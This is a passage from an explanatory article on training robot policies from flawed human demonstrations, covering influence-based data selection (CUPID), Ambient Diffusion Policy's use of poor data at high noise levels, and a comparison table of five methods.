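Suppose there are two successful test runs and two failed ones. One demonstration has influences of 3 and 2 on the successes and 1 and 0 on the failures, so its score is (3 + 2 − 1 − 0)/4 = 1. Another has influences of 1 and 1 on the successes and 4 and 2 on the failures, so its score is −1. Engineers would remove the second demonstration, even though it shows the operator completing the task.

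Agia and colleagues used 100 test runs per task in simulation and 25 on a real robot arm. The data for each of the three real-robot tasks had a different flaw.

- In Figure-8, the robot ties a rope around a cleat, and some demonstrations were poor. Choosing data with CUPID improved success by 38% on average.
- In TuckBox, the robot puts a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest lifted it into position first. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed, while policies trained on CUPID's selections succeeded in 84–88% of attempts.
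- In Bookshelf, the right way to pull out a book depended on whether another book lay on top, but the demonstrations also linked each method to a background colour. Success rose from 44% to 84% when CUPID removed the demonstrations that taught the robot to rely on the colour.

Each real-world success rate comes from 25 attempts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the last two improvements are too large to be due to chance.

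Demonstrations that people judge better can produce worse policies. DemInf and CUPID are both methods for selecting demonstrations. On three robomimic tasks, DemInf selected the demonstrations with the highest human quality ratings, but policies trained on CUPID's lower-rated selections did as well or better. In TuckBox, methods that select for consistent movements tended to select the sliding demonstrations, which varied less but taught the strategy that failed.

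Human ratings are still informative. Combining CUPID's score with a measure of how consistent each demonstration's influence was gave the best results on robomimic's mixed-quality data. This combination beat selection by human ratings in three of five comparisons, but in TuckBox it also preferred the sliding demonstrations.

How much data to remove depends on the task. About 15% of the demonstrations were enough for lifting a cube, whereas removing almost any demonstration hurt performance on the task with the nut and the rod. CUPID does not determine how much to remove. It also scores each demonstration separately, so it can miss pairs that are useful only together. Calculating the scores takes about as much compute as training the policy.

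CUPID's data selections may carry over to larger models. π0, an earlier generalist robot model, also improved when Agia and colleagues fine-tuned it on data that CUPID had chosen for small policies. Broad pre-training had evidently not stopped poor demonstrations from harming π0's performance.

### Using poor data only at some noise levels

The methods described so far keep or discard a whole action. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) keeps one aspect of a movement and discards another. The method relies on the order in which a diffusion policy generates a movement as it removes noise. The policy determines the coarse plan, such as which way to go round an obstacle, at high noise levels, and then details, such as how smoothly to move, at low noise levels.

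This order arises because noise hides small differences first. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If a shaky hand shifts one point on a path by 1 centimetre, even the best possible guesser, seeing only the point with noise added, could tell whether the hand was shaky or steady only 52% of the time. If two routes are 50 centimetres apart, the guesser could tell which one was taken 99% of the time.

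A shaky demonstration looks the same as a steady one at high noise levels, so it is safe to use there. To find the lowest safe level, engineers can train a classifier to distinguish good data from poor data and increase the noise until it can no longer tell them apart. If a demonstration has sound details but the wrong plan, training can use it only at low noise levels, where the policy relies mainly on neighbouring moments in the movement. Training uses good data at every noise level.

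Wei and colleagues compared the method with training on good data alone and with training on good and flawed data at every noise level, mixed at the best weight they found. The first test was a maze, with 50 smooth paths and 5,000 jerky ones. The second used a robot arm among obstacles. In the third, a robot sorted coloured blocks into two bins, with 50 correct demonstrations and 200 that put the colours in the wrong bins.

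| Test | Good data only | Both kinds, all noise levels | Ambient Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, success | 57.5% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Maze, jerkiness | 31.9 | 62.2 | 31.0 |
| Arm among obstacles, success | 46.0% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| Arm among obstacles, jerkiness | 3.9 | 42.7 | 31.4 |
| Blocks placed in either bin | 61.9% | 87.2% | 95.0% |
| Placed blocks in the correct bin | 98.6% | 26.0% | 98.2% |

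In the maze, the policy learned the routes from the jerky paths without their jerkiness. In the sorting task, it learned to grasp from demonstrations that put nearly everything in the wrong place. The arm inherited more of the flaws in its demonstrations and still moved about eight times as jerkily as it did with good data alone.

A further maze test supports the explanation. The researchers trained a policy on only jerky paths at high noise levels and only smooth paths at low noise levels. The policy succeeded 99.0% of the time and moved as smoothly as before, so it had learned the entire coarse plan from the jerky paths.

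Wei and colleagues also added up to 48 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of robot recordings, to a few demonstrations of two real tasks. A policy trained only on 50 good demonstrations of clearing a table completed 68.2% of the task. Adding the outside data at every noise level gained only 2–3 points, and the new method beat that mixture by 12%. In the second task, building towers of blocks, the new method's towers were on average 33% taller than those built with the mixture and 84% taller than those built with good data alone. Each policy had only 20 attempts, and the advantage on the table task shrank with 150 good demonstrations.

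The method handles faults in the actions, but not differences in what the robot observes. Slowness may also be hard for it to handle, because a slow operator covers less distance in each action chunk, and only a lot of noise would hide such a coarse difference.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Faults it can remove | Faults it tends to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered cloning | A return or success mark for each episode | Those that usually lower the return | Lucky choices, and faults in successful episodes |
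| Advantage weighting | Rewards and a learned value function | Actions that are worse than average for the situation | Errors that everyone makes in that situation |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Rewards, a learned value function and broad coverage | Random slips, and poor choices over many steps | Errors for which the data show no alternative |
| CUPID | Test runs marked as successes or failures | Habits that make the policy fail, even if the demonstrator succeeded | Faults that do not affect success |
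| Ambient Diffusion Policy | A trusted clean subset | Poor details in a sound plan, or the reverse | Faults in the clean subset |

None of these papers tests all five methods on the same recordings, so readers cannot use the table to rank them. The choice of method depends first on what a team already has. A company with human demonstrations and no rewards could run its robot 25 times and use CUPID, or have an expert record 50 careful demonstrations and treat everything else as poor data.

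The scoring rule matters as much as the method. If a success scores 1 however long it takes, the scores give the first four methods little basis for removing slowness. With a reward of −1 per step, a filter would discard the slowest recordings first. Tang and colleagues get a similar effect by discounting later rewards, so an early success is worth more than a late one.

Choosing which recordings to train on cannot give the robot information missing from its observations, such as the position of an object that its cameras never show.
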